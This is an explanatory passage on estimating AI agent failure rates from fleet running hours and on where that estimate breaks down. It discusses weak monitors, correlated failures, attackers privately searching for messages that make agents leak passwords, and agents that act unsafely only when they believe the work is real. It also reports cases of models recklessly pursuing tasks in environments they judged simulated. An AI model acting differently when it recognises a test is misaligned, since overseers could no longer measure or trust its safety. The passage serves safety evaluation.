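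A large fleet also collects evidence quickly. In 30 hours, it would accumulate the 30 million failure-free hours needed to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The three billion hours needed for 10⁻⁹ would take 125 days. More hours are needed if the monitor misses failures. If it catches only 23% of unsafe actions, as a simple pattern search did in the audit by Rahman and colleagues, a claim of 10⁻⁷ requires 130 million hours without a detected failure, which the fleet would still reach in less than six days.

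Lack of running time is a much smaller obstacle to measuring failure rates for widely used agents than for aircraft. Finding the failures and keeping one version in use for long enough are harder problems. A third is that harm occurs while the evidence accumulates, so a developer can't responsibly use a million agents to discover whether they cause catastrophes.

### Where a constant rate breaks down

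The fleet calculation gives the right average even if the agents fail together, but the failures could then come in large batches. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an input that misleads one copy may mislead thousands. Suppose all failures come from shared triggers, such as faulty updates, that each make 10,000 agents fail at once. One trigger every 11.4 years would still average 876 failures a year.

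In any year, this fleet has a 92% chance of no failures. After a year without failures, its developer could point to 8.8 billion failure-free agent-hours, which would seem to support a failure rate below 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The true average would be almost 300 times higher. For this kind of risk, the number of different situations the agents have faced is better evidence than the number of hours they have run.

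Attackers can deliberately raise an agent's failure rate. Suppose one kind of malicious message makes an agent leak passwords once in a million random attempts. An attacker who can test ten million variations on a private copy will almost certainly find one that works, and can then send it to every agent. The failure rate before the attack does not predict the rate afterwards, which depends on how many agents the attacker reaches and how quickly the developer responds.

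Test results can also be misleading if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent takes unsafe actions only when it believes its work is real, and it recognises 99% of tests. The measured failure rate will then be 100 times too low, and a longer test will narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

An agent could also look more dangerous in tests than in ordinary use if it takes more risks in what it believes is a simulation. In Anthropic's four cases, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Such behavior could still do real damage if the test environment is connected to the outside world. Records from real use avoid part of this problem, but only if the agent can't tell which runs its developer will examine.
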